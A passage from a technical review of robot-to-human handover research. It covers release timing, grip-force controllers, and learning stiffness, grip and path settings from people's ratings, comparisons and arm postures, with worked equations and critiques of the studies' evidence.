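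The receiver's attention matters for a similar reason. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), receivers rated the timing as better when the robot handed over an object without stopping than when it stopped. That study assumed the receiver was always paying attention, but the people in the typing game were not.

Warnings probably change the best delay too, because a person who knows what is coming can use the time to get ready. In Keenan and Dessing's (2025) *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, people took a peg from a robot arm in virtual reality and performed better when they could see earlier how they would have to pick it up. The experiment measured performance rather than preference, and no study here changed the warning and then asked people again which delay they preferred. Leusmann and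 colleagues found that they needed a sound to mark when the gripper closed, because without it people were unsure when it would close.

Practice can change people's timing within minutes. In *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, receivers in human handovers reacted faster over the course of six trials. A delay that feels right at the start of a session may therefore feel long by the end.

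People's prior experience with robots may also matter. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), 28 pairs solved escape-room puzzles with a robot that either spoke up unprompted or waited to be addressed. Overall ratings of the two approaches did not differ significantly, but people with prior robot experience judged them differently from people without it. The robot helped mostly through conversation, so this is only indirect evidence about handovers.

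A robot that keeps adapting may also prevent people from getting used to it. Receivers in the human experiment did not become faster when the handover position changed on every trial. *Optimizing human-robot handovers* argues that a robot that replans each handover is harder to predict than one that repeats the same movement. Tying the delivery to an event the person can see could avoid this problem. For example, a robot could fetch the next plate early but extend its arm only when the previous plate is on the shelf. The delay would then vary with the person's workload, but the rule they have to learn would stay the same.

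## How firmly to grip and how stiffly to move, learned from ratings and comparisons

A robot that offers an object at the right moment still has to let go of it well. To work out how the release should feel, some engineers measured human givers and copied them. Kupcsik and colleagues instead asked receivers to rate and compare a robot's handovers, and had the robot adjust how firmly it gripped and how stiffly its arm moved to raise its score.

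### How people let go

In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) had 18 people pass weighted objects to each other in pairs while sensors recorded both partners' grip and load forces. Givers and receivers adjusted their grip in a similar way as their own share of the load changed. Givers kept squeezing lightly after they had stopped carrying any weight, which fits what the researchers call an implicit social contract that makes the giver responsible for the object's safety.

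In *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, Medina, Duvallet and colleagues recorded 25 handovers of a 560-gram object among three people. The giver's grip again fell almost linearly with their share of the load. As the load shifted to the receiver, the giver's hand sank and the receiver's rose by a few centimetres. A robot that holds its arm rigid while it opens its fingers therefore copies the release of grip but not the arm movement.

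Human givers also use sight to control their release. According to *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, they start to release at contact however fast the receiver is reaching, but they release faster when the receiver's hand arrives faster. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* adds that givers who couldn't see released later, which made the transfer longer, whereas a glove that dulled the sense of touch made no difference. Döhring, Müller and Joch (2020), in *Grip-force modulation in human-to-human object handovers*, likewise found that changing what the partners could sense strongly affected the release delay and the length of the transfer. The review found only four studies that had recorded grip forces, so these conclusions come from a small body of work.

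The newest recordings, from *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2025), cover heavier objects. Five pairs of people performed 3,235 handovers with a baton weighing between 1.0 and 2.0 kg. Adding a kilogram made both the transfer and the giver's release significantly longer. Receivers pulled harder on heavier batons, but not in proportion to the weight. At every weight, the receiver's grip overtook the giver's before the load shifted, as in the group's earlier recordings, which means human givers are already letting go while they still carry most of the weight.

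### A controller built on the human measurements

In 2013 Chan, Parker and colleagues turned the roughly linear relation into a rule for a robot giver:

F_grip = k · F_load + F_extra

Here F_load is the load force the robot measures, k sets how tightly it grips for each newton of load, and F_extra is a small reserve modeled on the human giver's last light squeeze. The right k depends on the object's mass, shape and material. The 350-gram mug needs at least 3.4 N from each finger when the robot carries all of it. If k is 1.2 and the reserve is 0.4 N, the robot squeezes with 4.5 N at first, 2.4 N when the person has taken half the weight, and 0.4 N when the person has all of it. The robot opens its hand completely when the load falls below a set threshold.

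In the doctoral thesis *Research on Affordance-Focused Learning and Generalization through Observation of Proper Handovers*, Chan reports that users preferred this controller to existing ones and that it made handovers safer and smoother. An unsuitable controller more than doubled the natural transfer time, and receivers had to use over 70% more effort to take the object. Some people became frustrated, and some objects fell.

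The rule needs a gripper that can control its force accurately, and many can't. Chan, Kumagai and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of a robot-human object handover controller on a compliant underactuated hand*, applied the rule to a robot with flexible fingers. They estimated grip force from the difference between the finger joints' expected and actual positions.

Another limit of the rule is that it loosens the grip only after the load has dropped, whereas human givers begin loosening at contact. Even with better hardware, a robot that follows the rule will always start releasing slightly later than a person would. How much this matters depends on what receivers notice.

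### What receivers think of a release

In *Optimal Interaction Forces for Natural Robot-Human Handover*, Hendrich, Liebrecht and colleagues asked users to score handovers from 0 to 15. A robot arm held out objects of different weights and let go when the user's force passed a release threshold, set between 0.5 and 20 N. Everyone disliked thresholds above 10 N, and thresholds of 1 N or lower scored best. People accepted higher thresholds for heavier objects. Changing the arm's stiffness or turning the gripper affected the scores much less.

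The preferred release threshold of 1 N is easy to implement but risky. Hendrich and colleagues note that a low threshold can trigger by accident, and under Li and colleagues' 1 N rule, only about two thirds of handovers to blindfolded receivers were completed. Someone rating how a single release felt has no reason to mark it down for the drops that the threshold would cause over a month of use.

Khanna and colleagues tested a release rule that a neural network had learned from handovers between their human pairs. The network uses the last 0.83 seconds of load and pull, together with the object's weight, to estimate whether a human giver would have started to let go. The group's earlier version, trained on a single weight, did poorly with much lighter or heavier objects. Twenty people took identical-looking boxes of 90, 900 and 1,180 grams from a robot. The robot released each box either according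 to the learned rule, once the person carried half the load, or once the person pulled with 4 N.

For the two heavier boxes, people rated the learned rule as significantly more natural than the pull rule or the half-load rule. They also found the 900-gram box easiest to take when the robot used the learned rule. For the heaviest box, ease ratings did not differ significantly between the learned rule and the pull rule, and were lowest for the half-load rule.

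The learned rule was usually also the fastest. With the 900-gram box, it would have released first in 62% of handovers, and the half-load rule in only one of 361. People may therefore have liked the learned rule because it released early, not because it released like a human. But the results with the light box suggest that speed was not all that mattered. With that box, the half-load rule released almost at first touch, and several participants said this was too fast, with so little resistance that it did not feel human. A few liked it for that reason. Ratings for the light box did not differ significantly between rules. Those for the learned rule and the pull rule were unlikely to differ, because the network had no training data below 800 grams and the robot used the 4 N pull in both cases.

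Khanna and colleagues also argue that the pull rule is unreliable, because the pull never reached 4 N in about a quarter of the handovers with the heavier boxes. But they logged all three rules at once while only one controlled the gripper. If another rule had already opened the gripper, the person had no need to pull harder, so the method itself caused some of these misses. The ratings of safety and of the risk of dropping did not differ for any box. The gripper's large base kept the boxes from falling, so there was little danger for people to rate.

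In all of this work, researchers chose the release rule and receivers judged it afterwards. Kupcsik and colleagues let the judgements change the rule.

### Seven settings and a bottle of water

Kupcsik and colleagues used a seven-jointed arm with a three-fingered hand to hand over a 1.5-litre water bottle. They had in mind tasks such as handing drinks to passing runners. In each trial, the robot picked up the bottle and held it at a fixed place. A person walked up, took it, gave feedback and walked away. A depth camera measured the speed of the person's hand while they were more than a metre away, and the robot chose its handover settings before contact.

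Four of the seven settings govern the arm: its stiffness along each of three directions, and its resistance to being twisted, which is the same about every axis. The fifth governs the fingers. The hand could control only the position of its fingers, not their force, so the robot closes them further as it feels more load, and this setting is how much further they close for each unit of added load. The last two are distances. When the person's hand comes within the larger one, the robot starts moving the bottle towards it. Within the smaller one, the robot stops relying on the camera, because the hands may block its view, and extrapolates where the person's hand is going.

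The finger slope acts like a release threshold. At its starting value of 2.5, the fingers don't move until the person carries half the bottle's weight. At values above 5, the robot holds on until the person lifts with a force of 1.2 times the bottle's weight. Kupcsik and colleagues set the starting values by hand, choosing a firm grip so the robot would not drop bottles while learning.

### One estimate from two kinds of answer

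After a handover, the person could rate it from 1 to 10 or say whether it was better or worse than another. People gave ratings mostly to very good and very bad handovers, such as one in which the robot would not let go, and compared the rest. A method that accepted only ratings or only comparisons would have lost some of this feedback.

The robot combines them by assuming that both are noisy evidence about a single hidden reward for each handover. It estimates this reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For any finite list of handovers, a Gaussian process treats the unknown rewards as jointly normally distributed, with correlations that are higher the more alike the handovers are. Each handover is described here by eight numbers, the seven settings and the hand speed. In symbols, the rewards **R** start out as

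**R** ~ N(0, K), with K_ij = k(y_i, y_j)

where y_i holds the eight numbers for handover *i*, and the function *k*, called the kernel, turns the similarity of two handovers into a covariance.

The correlations let the robot learn about settings it has never tried. Suppose rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, ratings have an error of 1 point, and someone rates a handover 2 points above average. The robot raises its estimate for that handover by 1.6 points rather than 2, since part of the rating may be error. It also raises its estimate by 1.3 points for a similar setting whose reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and by less than 0.2 for a very different setting with a correlation of 0.1.

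A rating enters the estimate as the hidden reward plus normally distributed error. A comparison enters through the noisy-choice model in its probit form, which uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

P(A over B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / (√2 · σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The noise σ is how much a person's impression of the same handover varies from one occasion to the next, and the √2 appears because the impressions of both handovers vary. If σ is 1, a person picks the better of two handovers 76% of the time when they differ by one point, 92% when they differ by two and 98% when they differ by three. These figures are close to those of the logistic version, and either version would probably have worked.

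Multiplying the pieces gives the probability of any set of rewards in the light of all the answers:

P(**R** given the answers) ∝ (probability of each comparison) × (probability of each rating) × (starting probability of **R**)

The robot looks for the rewards that make this product largest. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The robot also chooses the noise levels and the kernel's parameters to fit the answers. The method reduces to ordinary Gaussian-process regression when there are only ratings, and to an existing method for learning preferences when there are only comparisons.

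Comparisons alone determine only the differences between handovers, so ratings supply the scale and comparisons place other handovers on it. Suppose the average reward is 6, and ratings have established that one handover is worth 7. The person never rates a second, quite different handover, but calls it better than the first. With the same spread of 2 points and a σ of 1, the best estimate for the second handover is about 7.6. If the person had called it worse, the estimate would be about 5.3.

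Ratings and comparisons may not reflect the same hidden reward. Khanna and colleagues asked their 20 participants about two ways of moving the box towards them, one of which used gentler acceleration for heavier boxes. When asked to choose, most participants called the adaptive motion more natural, but their ratings of naturalness on a seven-point scale showed no significant difference (p=.93). Comparisons may simply pick up differences too small to change a rating. But people asked to choose may also look for any difference and favour the more interesting option. A model that gives equal weight to both kinds of answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

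### Changing the settings in small steps

The robot doesn't commit to one group of settings. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over them and draws a fresh sample for each handover, which is how it explores. The centre of the distribution depends on the speed *s* of the person's hand:

average settings = a + A · s

The vector *a* holds seven values for a hand at rest, and *A* holds the amount each value changes for every extra metre per second of hand speed. *A* starts at zero, so the robot initially treats slow and fast receivers alike. Learning changes *a*, *A* and the width of the distribution.

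The robot completed 40 handovers before the first update and 10 more before each later one. For an update, it first re-estimates the reward of every handover so far. It then draws many hypothetical combinations of hand speed and settings and scores them with the reward estimate, which costs no physical handovers. Each combination receives a weight proportional to

exp((R − V(s)) / η)

where V(s) is a baseline for that hand speed. The baseline keeps the robot from favouring settings merely because they happened to meet an easy, slow receiver. If η is 1, a combination one point above its baseline counts 2.7 times as much as one at the baseline, and one a point below counts 0.37 times as much. The robot fits a new distribution to the weighted combinations and starts again.

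The robot limits the size of the step by choosing η so that the relative entropy between the new and old distributions, a measure of how far they differ, stays below 0.75. If only one setting moved and the width of the distribution stayed the same, this limit would allow a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, or about 60 newtons per metre for horizontal stiffness. If all seven settings moved by the same number of standard deviations, each could move less than half as far. The limit is sensible because the reward estimate is reliable only near settings that people have felt, and a large step would take the robot away from them.

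### What the robot learned

Kupcsik and colleagues repeated the whole process five times from the same starting point. The estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8, and the settings changed as shown in the table below, averaged over the runs. The last column adds the learned change for a hand moving at 1 metre per second.

| Setting | Start | Learned, hand at rest | Learned, hand at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
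| Rotational stiffness (Nm/rad) | 2.75 | 1.29 | 0.98 |
| Stiffness along the receiver's approach (N/m) | 275 | about 180 | about 235 |
| Stiffness in the direction that carries the weight (N/m) | 450 | 474 | 193 |
| Stiffness in the remaining direction (N/m) | 275 | about 180 | about 170 |
| Finger slope (1/N) | 2.5 | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Distance at which the robot stops using the camera (mm) | 200 | 269 | 315 |
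| Distance at which the robot starts moving to the hand (mm) | 600 | 541 | 550 |

The clearest change is the lower rotational stiffness, which lets the bottle turn to suit the person's hand. Someone pushing 10 centimetres from the bottle's axis needs about 14 N to twist it by 30 degrees at the starting stiffness, and about 7 N at the learned stiffness.

The change in grip is more surprising. With the learned slope, the fingers did not move until the person carried at least 0.8 of the weight, compared with half before learning. This made the robot less like human givers, who start to let go before the load has shifted. The bottle weighed about 20 N, so the person had to carry at least 16 N before the fingers moved. This also seems to contradict Hendrich and colleagues' finding that users liked thresholds of 1 N.

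Much of that conflict disappears once the direction of the force is clear. Anyone who takes a 20 N bottle must eventually lift with 20 N, so a robot that waits for 16 N of lift before letting go requires no extra effort. With a light cup, the same threshold would force the person to pull hard against the robot. Consistent with this, Hendrich and colleagues found that people tolerate higher thresholds for heavier objects. A threshold learned from the bottle is therefore more useful when expressed as a share of the object's weight than as an absolute force.

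How well the firm grip works also depends on the arm's stiffness. When the hand was nearly still, the settings people disliked typically combined firm fingers with a soft arm. The arm rose with the person's hand, so little of the weight reached them, and the fingers stayed closed for one to two seconds. To take 16 newtons, the person has to lift the arm about 3.4 centimetres at the learned stiffness of 474 newtons per metre, but would have to lift it 8 centimetres at 200. This explains why the robot made its arm softer horizontally and slightly stiffer in the direction that bears the weight.

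When the receiver was still, good handovers lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, about as long as handovers between two people. Within that range, people did not clearly prefer the quicker ones. When the receiver was moving fast, contact lasted 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, and people strongly preferred faster handovers.

For fast-moving hands, the robot learned to make its arm less than half as stiff in the weight-bearing direction as for still ones, which spares the person a jolt. It also learned to grip even more firmly. If the release point changes evenly with the finger slope, the robot waits until the person carries nearly the whole weight. People disliked this combination of firm fingers and a soft arm when standing still. It can work with fast hands because a hand moving at 1 metre per second takes only a tenth of a second to stretch the arm's soft spring the 10 centimetres needed to build up the load.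 Kupcsik and colleagues suggest that the extra grip also makes up for errors in the robot's position when it has little time to see what is happening.

*Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* found that human givers release faster for faster receivers. This is compatible with the robot finding because it concerns how quickly the grip falls once the release has begun, while the robot's slope sets how much load must pass to the person before the fingers start to move. A robot can wait for a larger share of the weight and still let go sooner if the weight arrives sooner.

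The learned adjustment does not extend to runners. The trials covered hand speeds from about 0.1 to 1 metre per second, below an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4. Because the rule is a straight line, the weight-bearing stiffness would reach zero at about 1.7 metres per second and become negative at higher speeds, which makes no physical sense. Using a robot to hand water to marathon runners would require new trials at running speed and probably a curved rule. In 2025, researchers returned to studying handovers to people who are walking.

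### How far to trust the rise from 6.8 to 8

After each update, the robot measured its progress by using the reward model it was training to estimate the average reward of the newest handovers. This is better than relying on predictions alone, because people had felt those handovers and responded to them. But many of the responses were comparisons, which the model had to convert into numerical scores, and an error in the model would affect both the choice of settings and their scores. People's use of the rating scale may also have drifted over a run.

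Part of the rise may come from less random variation in the settings rather than from better average settings. The 6.8 is an average over a wide spread of random variations on the hand-tuned settings, some so bad that the robot failed to let go. The hand-tuned settings themselves might have scored well above 6.8. A robot of this kind usually narrows the spread as it learns, which alone would raise the average score even if the average settings stayed the same.

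How much a gain of 1.2 points matters to a receiver is also hard to judge, because Kupcsik and colleagues fitted σ, the noise in people's answers, but did not publish its value. If σ is 1, a receiver would prefer the learned handover to the original one about 80% of the time. If σ is 3, that falls to about 61%, and few people would notice the improvement in daily use.

The physical measurements provide some support that does not depend on the reward model. The handovers people preferred had lower forces and more gradual changes in force, especially along the direction in which a fast receiver was moving. But the published force curves show only one typical liked example and one typical disliked example for each kind of handover. These examples help explain the preferences, but they do not show how often the learned settings produced handovers people liked.

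In a simple direct test, new people could have taken the bottle several times with the original settings and several times with the learned ones, in random order and without knowing which was which. Also testing Chan's controller, or a plain rule such as release at 80% of the weight with an arm of moderate stiffness, would have shown whether 40 or more handovers of feedback per run improved on what an engineer could have guessed.

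Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that they used one object and a small number of people. The small number of people matters more for the question of personal preference. The only thing the robot took into account about the receiver was hand speed, and the published settings are averages over five runs, which may hide differences between people. The method could accept a person's identity as a ninth number, but the robot would then need enough handovers with each person to separate their tastes from the noise in their answers. Letting people choose their own release threshold would avoid the reward model, but only for as many settings as they have the patience to compare.

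## One learned setting for receivers who are walking

Kupcsik and colleagues were thinking of runners, but their robot held its bottle in one place and people came to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, built a robot arm that hands objects to people who keep walking. They took the path of the robot's hand from recordings of human givers, then used people's preferences to set four numbers that control how the arm follows this path and when it lets go.

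### A path borrowed from human givers

The researchers recorded 1,000 handovers between people. In 900 of them the receiver walked straight towards the giver, and in the other 100 the receiver wandered or paused. An overhead camera tracked the receiver's position on the floor. Motion-capture cameras tracked the object, and the researchers used its position in place of the giver's wrist position because the body tracking was too noisy.

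When a new person approaches, the robot compares their route so far with every recorded one. For each recording, it has a model of which way that receiver was heading at each point on the floor. The model is confident near the recorded route and uncertain far from it. The distance between the new route and recording *k* is

d_k = average over time of [κ · (1 − cos θ) + σ²]

Here θ is the angle between the person's walking direction and the direction the model predicts at that spot, σ² is the model's uncertainty there, and κ sets how much direction counts. The similarity is e^(−d_k), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as d_k grows.

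The robot keeps the most similar recordings. In each one, it finds the moment when the receiver was closest to where the new person is now, and takes the giver's movement from that moment on. It averages these movements, giving more weight to the more similar recordings. Suppose three recordings have distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Their weights are 46%, 34% and 21%, so if the three givers held the object at heights of 100, 110 and 120 centimetres, the robot aims for about 107. It repeats the calculation as the person walks, so it can respond if they pause or take a detour.

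On recordings left out of the training data, the predicted path had a typical error of 55 millimetres for direct routes and 62 for wandering ones. A transformer, a type of neural network, had errors of 68 and 71 millimetres respectively. These errors measure how closely the robot would copy a human giver, which is not quite the same as how well it would suit the receiver.

The comparison of routes also leaves out the receiver's height and walking speed. It uses floor position and walking direction, so a tall person and a short person who walk the same route get the same path. If someone walks more slowly than the recorded receivers did, the robot's forecast runs ahead of them until new camera images correct it.

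### Twenty rounds of tuning

The arm follows the path as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target. The damper's force depends on the difference in speed between the arm and the target, and the damping sets how strong that force is for a given difference. Because the arm lags behind the target, the robot aims at where the target will be a moment later.

| Setting | Range searched | Learned value |
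|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 80 to 140 | 114.3 |
| Damping | 10 to 20 | 17.1 |
| Look-ahead time | 0 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Release threshold | 5 to 20 | 7.1 |

Kim and colleagues give no units for these values, but the units are presumably newtons per metre, newton-seconds per metre, seconds and newtons. If so, the arm is softer in every direction than Kupcsik and colleagues' arm. Someone who pulls slowly has to move the gripper about 6 centimetres off its path before it opens. Someone who pulls it away at just over 0.4 metres per second meets 7.1 N from the damping alone, so the gripper opens almost at once. The same threshold can therefore feel quite different to someone who stops and someone who walks on, which is a good reason to tune the four settings together.

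The tuning ran for 20 rounds using CoSpar, a procedure other researchers had developed for walking exoskeletons. It modeled people's comparisons with a Gaussian process, much as Kupcsik and colleagues did, but without ratings. Kim and colleagues do not say who made the comparisons or how many people did.

Twenty rounds are too few to support the decimal places in the learned values. If each round produced one comparison and people picked the better handover 80% of the time, even perfectly chosen queries would narrow each of the four settings only to about two fifths of its range. The values are better read as a rough region, with a fairly low release threshold and a short look-ahead.

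The search range also limited what the robot could learn. It started at 5 N, although Hendrich and colleagues had found that people liked release thresholds of 1 N or lower. A higher minimum may be sensible for an arm that is moving when the person takes the object, since the motion can disturb the force reading, but the engineers had ruled out the thresholds people liked most in the earlier study before any participant gave an answer.

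### Walking on against stopping

Eight people in their twenties and thirties tried the finished system. They walked along a passage, took an object from the robot and went on to the far end. In the moving version, they could take the object anywhere along the way. In the stationary version, they entered a marked area, where the robot delivered the object once it detected their right hand. Each person did both versions five times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5 after every handover.

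Comfort averaged 4.3 for the moving version and 3.1 for the stationary one (p<.01). The time from leaving the start to the gripper's release averaged 3.2 seconds for the moving version and 6.9 seconds for the stationary one (p<.001). Both differences are large, whether measured by the published effect sizes (0.79 for comfort and 1.92 for time) or by those calculated from the published averages and standard deviations (about 1.7 and 4.0). The published effect sizes are less than half the calculated ones.

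It's less clear what caused them. The stationary robot waited two seconds after detecting the hand to make sure the detection was stable. Kim and colleagues subtracted this delay from the times, but the participants had still waited nearly nine seconds for the object before they rated their comfort. In the moving version, people could also meet the robot earlier in the passage, which shortens the measured time even if the whole walk takes just as long.

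A robot that held the object out at a fixed place while the person was still approaching would have removed most of the waiting, with no need for recordings of human givers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for letting people keep moving than for the learned path. It provides no evidence about the preference learning, because nobody compared tuned and untuned versions in this part of the study.

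### Twenty-nine choices out of forty

Kim and colleagues tested the preference learning separately. Each of the eight volunteers made five comparisons between the moving robot in its tuned setting and the same robot in a random setting. They preferred the tuned setting in 29 of the 40 comparisons, or 72.5% (p=.006).

The researchers drew the random settings from the ranges in the table, and most values in those ranges would make a poor handover. If every value was equally likely, two thirds of the random release thresholds were above 10 N, a level everyone disliked in Hendrich and colleagues' experiment, and only one in seven was below the learned 7.1 N. The average random look-ahead was half a second, more than three times the learned value. An engineer who had chosen a low threshold and a short look-ahead might have beaten the random settings as often as the learned setting did.

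Beating random settings proves little, as the noisy-choice model helps to show. If people always recognised the better handover, a setting that won 72.5% of the time would be better than 72.5% of the alternatives. People make errors, so the tuned setting probably ranked higher. If they recognise the better handover 80% of the time, it would rank above about seven eighths of the alternatives. That is a good result for 20 rounds, but it leaves plenty of room for a hand-picked setting to be better.

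As in the test with HERB, the p-value is too low because each person made several of the choices. It rises to about .03 if the correlation between one person's choices is 0.2, and to about .10 if it is 0.5.

More important for personal preference, the total doesn't show how the eight people differed. Everyone could have chosen the tuned setting three or four times out of five, which would mean it suits everybody moderately well. The total would also be 29 if five people chose it every time and the other three chose it only four times in 15 between them, which would mean it suits most people very well and some badly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one solution for everyone, and they name height and walking speed as differences it does not handle.

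### A rival close to the learned setting

Researchers can make such a test harder by choosing alternatives that are nearly as good. Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, did this with a four-legged robot that sits down and offers a front foot to shake. Each of 25 people made 10 choices between pairs of random handshakes, from which the robot learned how far, how fast and how stiffly to move its foot for that person. Afterwards, 19 people were happy with their handshake, five were neutral and one was displeased.

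Each person then compared their learned handshake with six altered versions, each with one setting moved up or down by between a fifth and a quarter of its range. People preferred their learned handshake in 71.5% of these trials. That is almost the same percentage as in Kim and colleagues' test, but the alternatives here were much more similar to the learned handshake, so the result is better evidence that the learning had found a good region of settings.

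This is still not evidence that people need different handshakes, because nobody tried another person's setting or the group's average. The learned settings clustered around a medium handshake. Movement averaged 4.9 centimetres in a range from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres between people, while the altered versions differed by 2 centimetres. For stiffness, the standard deviation was 22 and the alteration was 40. Most people's own handshake was therefore closer to the group average than to the altered versions they rejected, and they might have liked the average just as much.

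Some of the variation may also come from the learning itself. The robot started from random guesses and asked about random pairs, so it could have learned different settings for the same person in two separate runs. To measure this, Chappuis and colleagues would have had to repeat the 10 choices with the same people on another day.

### Tuning the movement to each person

*Adaptive Robot-Human Handovers with Preference Learning* (2023), by Perovic, Iori and colleagues, presents a method that gives each receiver their own setting. Perovic's doctoral thesis, *Human-Centered Learning for Human-Robot Interaction and Manipulation* (2025), describes the method as interactive, with the robot learning from each user's feedback to tailor the handover to them.

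The method builds on a robot that reacts when something disturbs or interrupts the handover. In *DMP-based reactive robot-to-human handover in perturbed scenarios* (2023), Iori, Perovic and colleagues tested this robot with two sets of parameters. With one set, people perceived the interaction as significantly better, and task performance did not get significantly worse. If the benefit of a reactive robot depends on its parameters, it makes sense to ask people which parameters they prefer.

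The robot's movements come from dynamic movement primitives, equations that pull the hand towards a goal along a path learned from a demonstration. In one common form, they are

ż = c · [α(β(g − p) − z) + f], ṗ = c · z

where *p* is the hand's position, *g* the goal and *z* a scaled velocity. The constants α and β set how strongly the goal attracts the hand and how quickly its motion settles, and *f* is a push that reproduces the shape of the demonstration. The number *c* sets the pace. Doubling it halves the duration but leaves the path unchanged, and moving *g* redirects the hand smoothly. A person's preferences can therefore change a few numbers without the robot having to learn a new movement. According to Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*, the 2023 handover work adjusts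 how long the movement takes and how it behaves near its end point.

Cella and colleagues combined the same two ingredients in a different task, and their results give an idea of how much people's settings can differ. A robot arm held a workpiece of about one square metre and turned it as the person's hand turned, while the person spray-painted it with food colouring. Over 15 rounds, fifteen people each tuned the pace, how quickly the robot reacted and how much it amplified the hand's rotation. After each round, they said whether the new settings were better than, worse than or as good as the best so far.

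The preferred duration ranged from about 14 to about 50 seconds. The robot only allowed durations between 10 and 50 seconds, so the slowest painter may have wanted more time. No single pace could suit this group. Even a compromise of 26 seconds would be nearly twice as long as the fastest painter wanted and about half as long as the slowest chose.

The other two settings varied more predictably, because people of similar height tended to choose similar values. A painter whose shoulder was below the starting height of the workpiece chose some of the highest values for both, which helped make up for the poor starting position. A robot could estimate these two settings by measuring a person's height, but would have to learn the pace by asking them or watching them work.

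Cella and colleagues compared the tuned robot with one that held the workpiece still. With the tuned robot, all 15 people moved their hands less from side to side, by between 29% and 73%. This shows that turning the workpiece helps, but a moving robot with one shared setting might have achieved much of the reduction. Painting also takes far longer than a handover, so people's pace can differ more. The spread in preferred durations makes it plausible that personal handover timing would help, but doesn't show how much.

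### Receivers the robot meets only once

Tuning a robot to each person takes time. The handshake robot needed 20 handshakes from each person, and the painting experiment took about an hour per person. That may be worthwhile for a colleague who will take parts from the same robot for months. Kim and colleagues' examples are a flyer handed out in a crowded street and a bottle of water at a marathon, where the robot may hand something to each person only once and can't ask them for repeated trials.

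A shared setting is a reasonable starting point for such brief meetings, and the robot can correct it as the person approaches. Kim and colleagues' camera already tracks the receiver's body, so the robot could raise the object for a taller person and adjust its look-ahead to their walking speed. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 20 centimetres during the learned look-ahead of 0.14 seconds, but only about 10 centimetres at half that speed.

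How someone likes to pull is harder to predict. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) reports that people pull on the object in different ways, and that some change how they pull after repeated handovers with the same robot. The study recommends that the robot keep adapting its release to the current user during the interaction, instead of using a fixed threshold. A setting learned from someone's first few handovers may therefore need correcting later, even if it was right at first.

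## Inferring comfortable arm postures from how people take an object

A robot can learn from the way someone takes an object, without interrupting them to ask for ratings or comparisons. Bestick and colleagues built a learning method on this idea in 2018. The handover configuration limits the arm postures a person can use to take the object, and the one they choose is evidence of what they find comfortable.

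The group had previously handwritten a rule for comfort, but could not tell whether it was right even for an average person. People also differ in which arm muscles are stronger, and age, injury or disability can restrict how they move. The new method lets a robot estimate the rule for each person.

### The cost of an arm posture

Bestick and colleagues describe a posture by the angles of the arm's joints. They assume that each person has one neutral posture, the most comfortable of all, and that discomfort grows with the squared distance from it:

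C(q) = w_1 · (q_1 − n_1)² + w_2 · (q_2 − n_2)² + …

Each joint has one term. In the first, q_1 is the joint's angle, n_1 is its angle in the neutral posture, and the weight w_1 represents how much the person minds moving that joint away from neutral.

The formula leaves out some things that probably matter. It gives bending the wrist 30 degrees forwards the same discomfort as bending it 30 degrees back. It adds up the discomfort of each joint separately, so it can't represent a twist that hurts only when the elbow is straight. It also doesn't include the weight of the object. Bestick and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and their method would work with other formulas.

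To find out which postures a person could use, the robot lists possible grasps on the parts of the object that its own gripper leaves free. For each grasp, it calculates arm postures that would bring the person's hand there. It then applies the noisy-choice model, with low cost in place of high value:

P(q) = exp(−C(q)) / (sum of exp(−C) over all reachable postures)

The weights therefore reflect both how much a person minds awkward postures and how consistently they choose. Doubling all the weights doubles every difference in cost, which makes the model predict more consistent choices. As a result, the robot can't distinguish someone who chooses erratically from someone who hardly minds awkward postures.

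### What one choice reveals

Suppose the arm has a single joint with angle q and neutral angle n, and the cost is ((q − n)/20°)². The robot has not determined whether n is 0° or 40°. It offers an object that the person can take with the joint at 10° or 50°, and the person takes it at 10°.

If the neutral posture is 0°, the two options have costs of 0.25 and 6.25, and the person picks 10° with a probability of 99.8%. If it is 40°, the costs are 2.25 and 0.25, and the probability of picking 10° is 11.9%. Picking 10° is therefore about 8.4 times as likely if the neutral posture is 0°, so the robot's confidence in 0° rises from 50% to 89%.

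If the only reachable postures were 10° and 12°, the probabilities of choosing 10° would be 53% and 43%. The choice would favour 0° by only 1.2 to 1, and the robot's confidence would rise to just 55%. The person takes the same posture in both cases, and only the available alternatives differ.

A real arm has too many possible neutral postures to list, so the robot keeps a large collection of guesses, called particles. After each handover, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed choice under that guess. It then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, which tends to duplicate guesses with high weights and drop those with low weights. The table below shows the update for four particles after the person chooses 10° over 50°.

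| Guess at the neutral posture | Probability before | Chance of choosing 10° under this guess | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25% | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 20° | 25% | 88.1% | 44.0% |
| 40° | 25% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| 60° | 25% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The choice shows that the neutral posture is probably below 30°, the midpoint of the two options, but it barely helps distinguish 0° from 20°. An offer that the person can take at −10° or 30° would distinguish them much better, since choosing −10° would favour 0° over 20° by 7.4 to 1.

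### Offering comfort or seeking information

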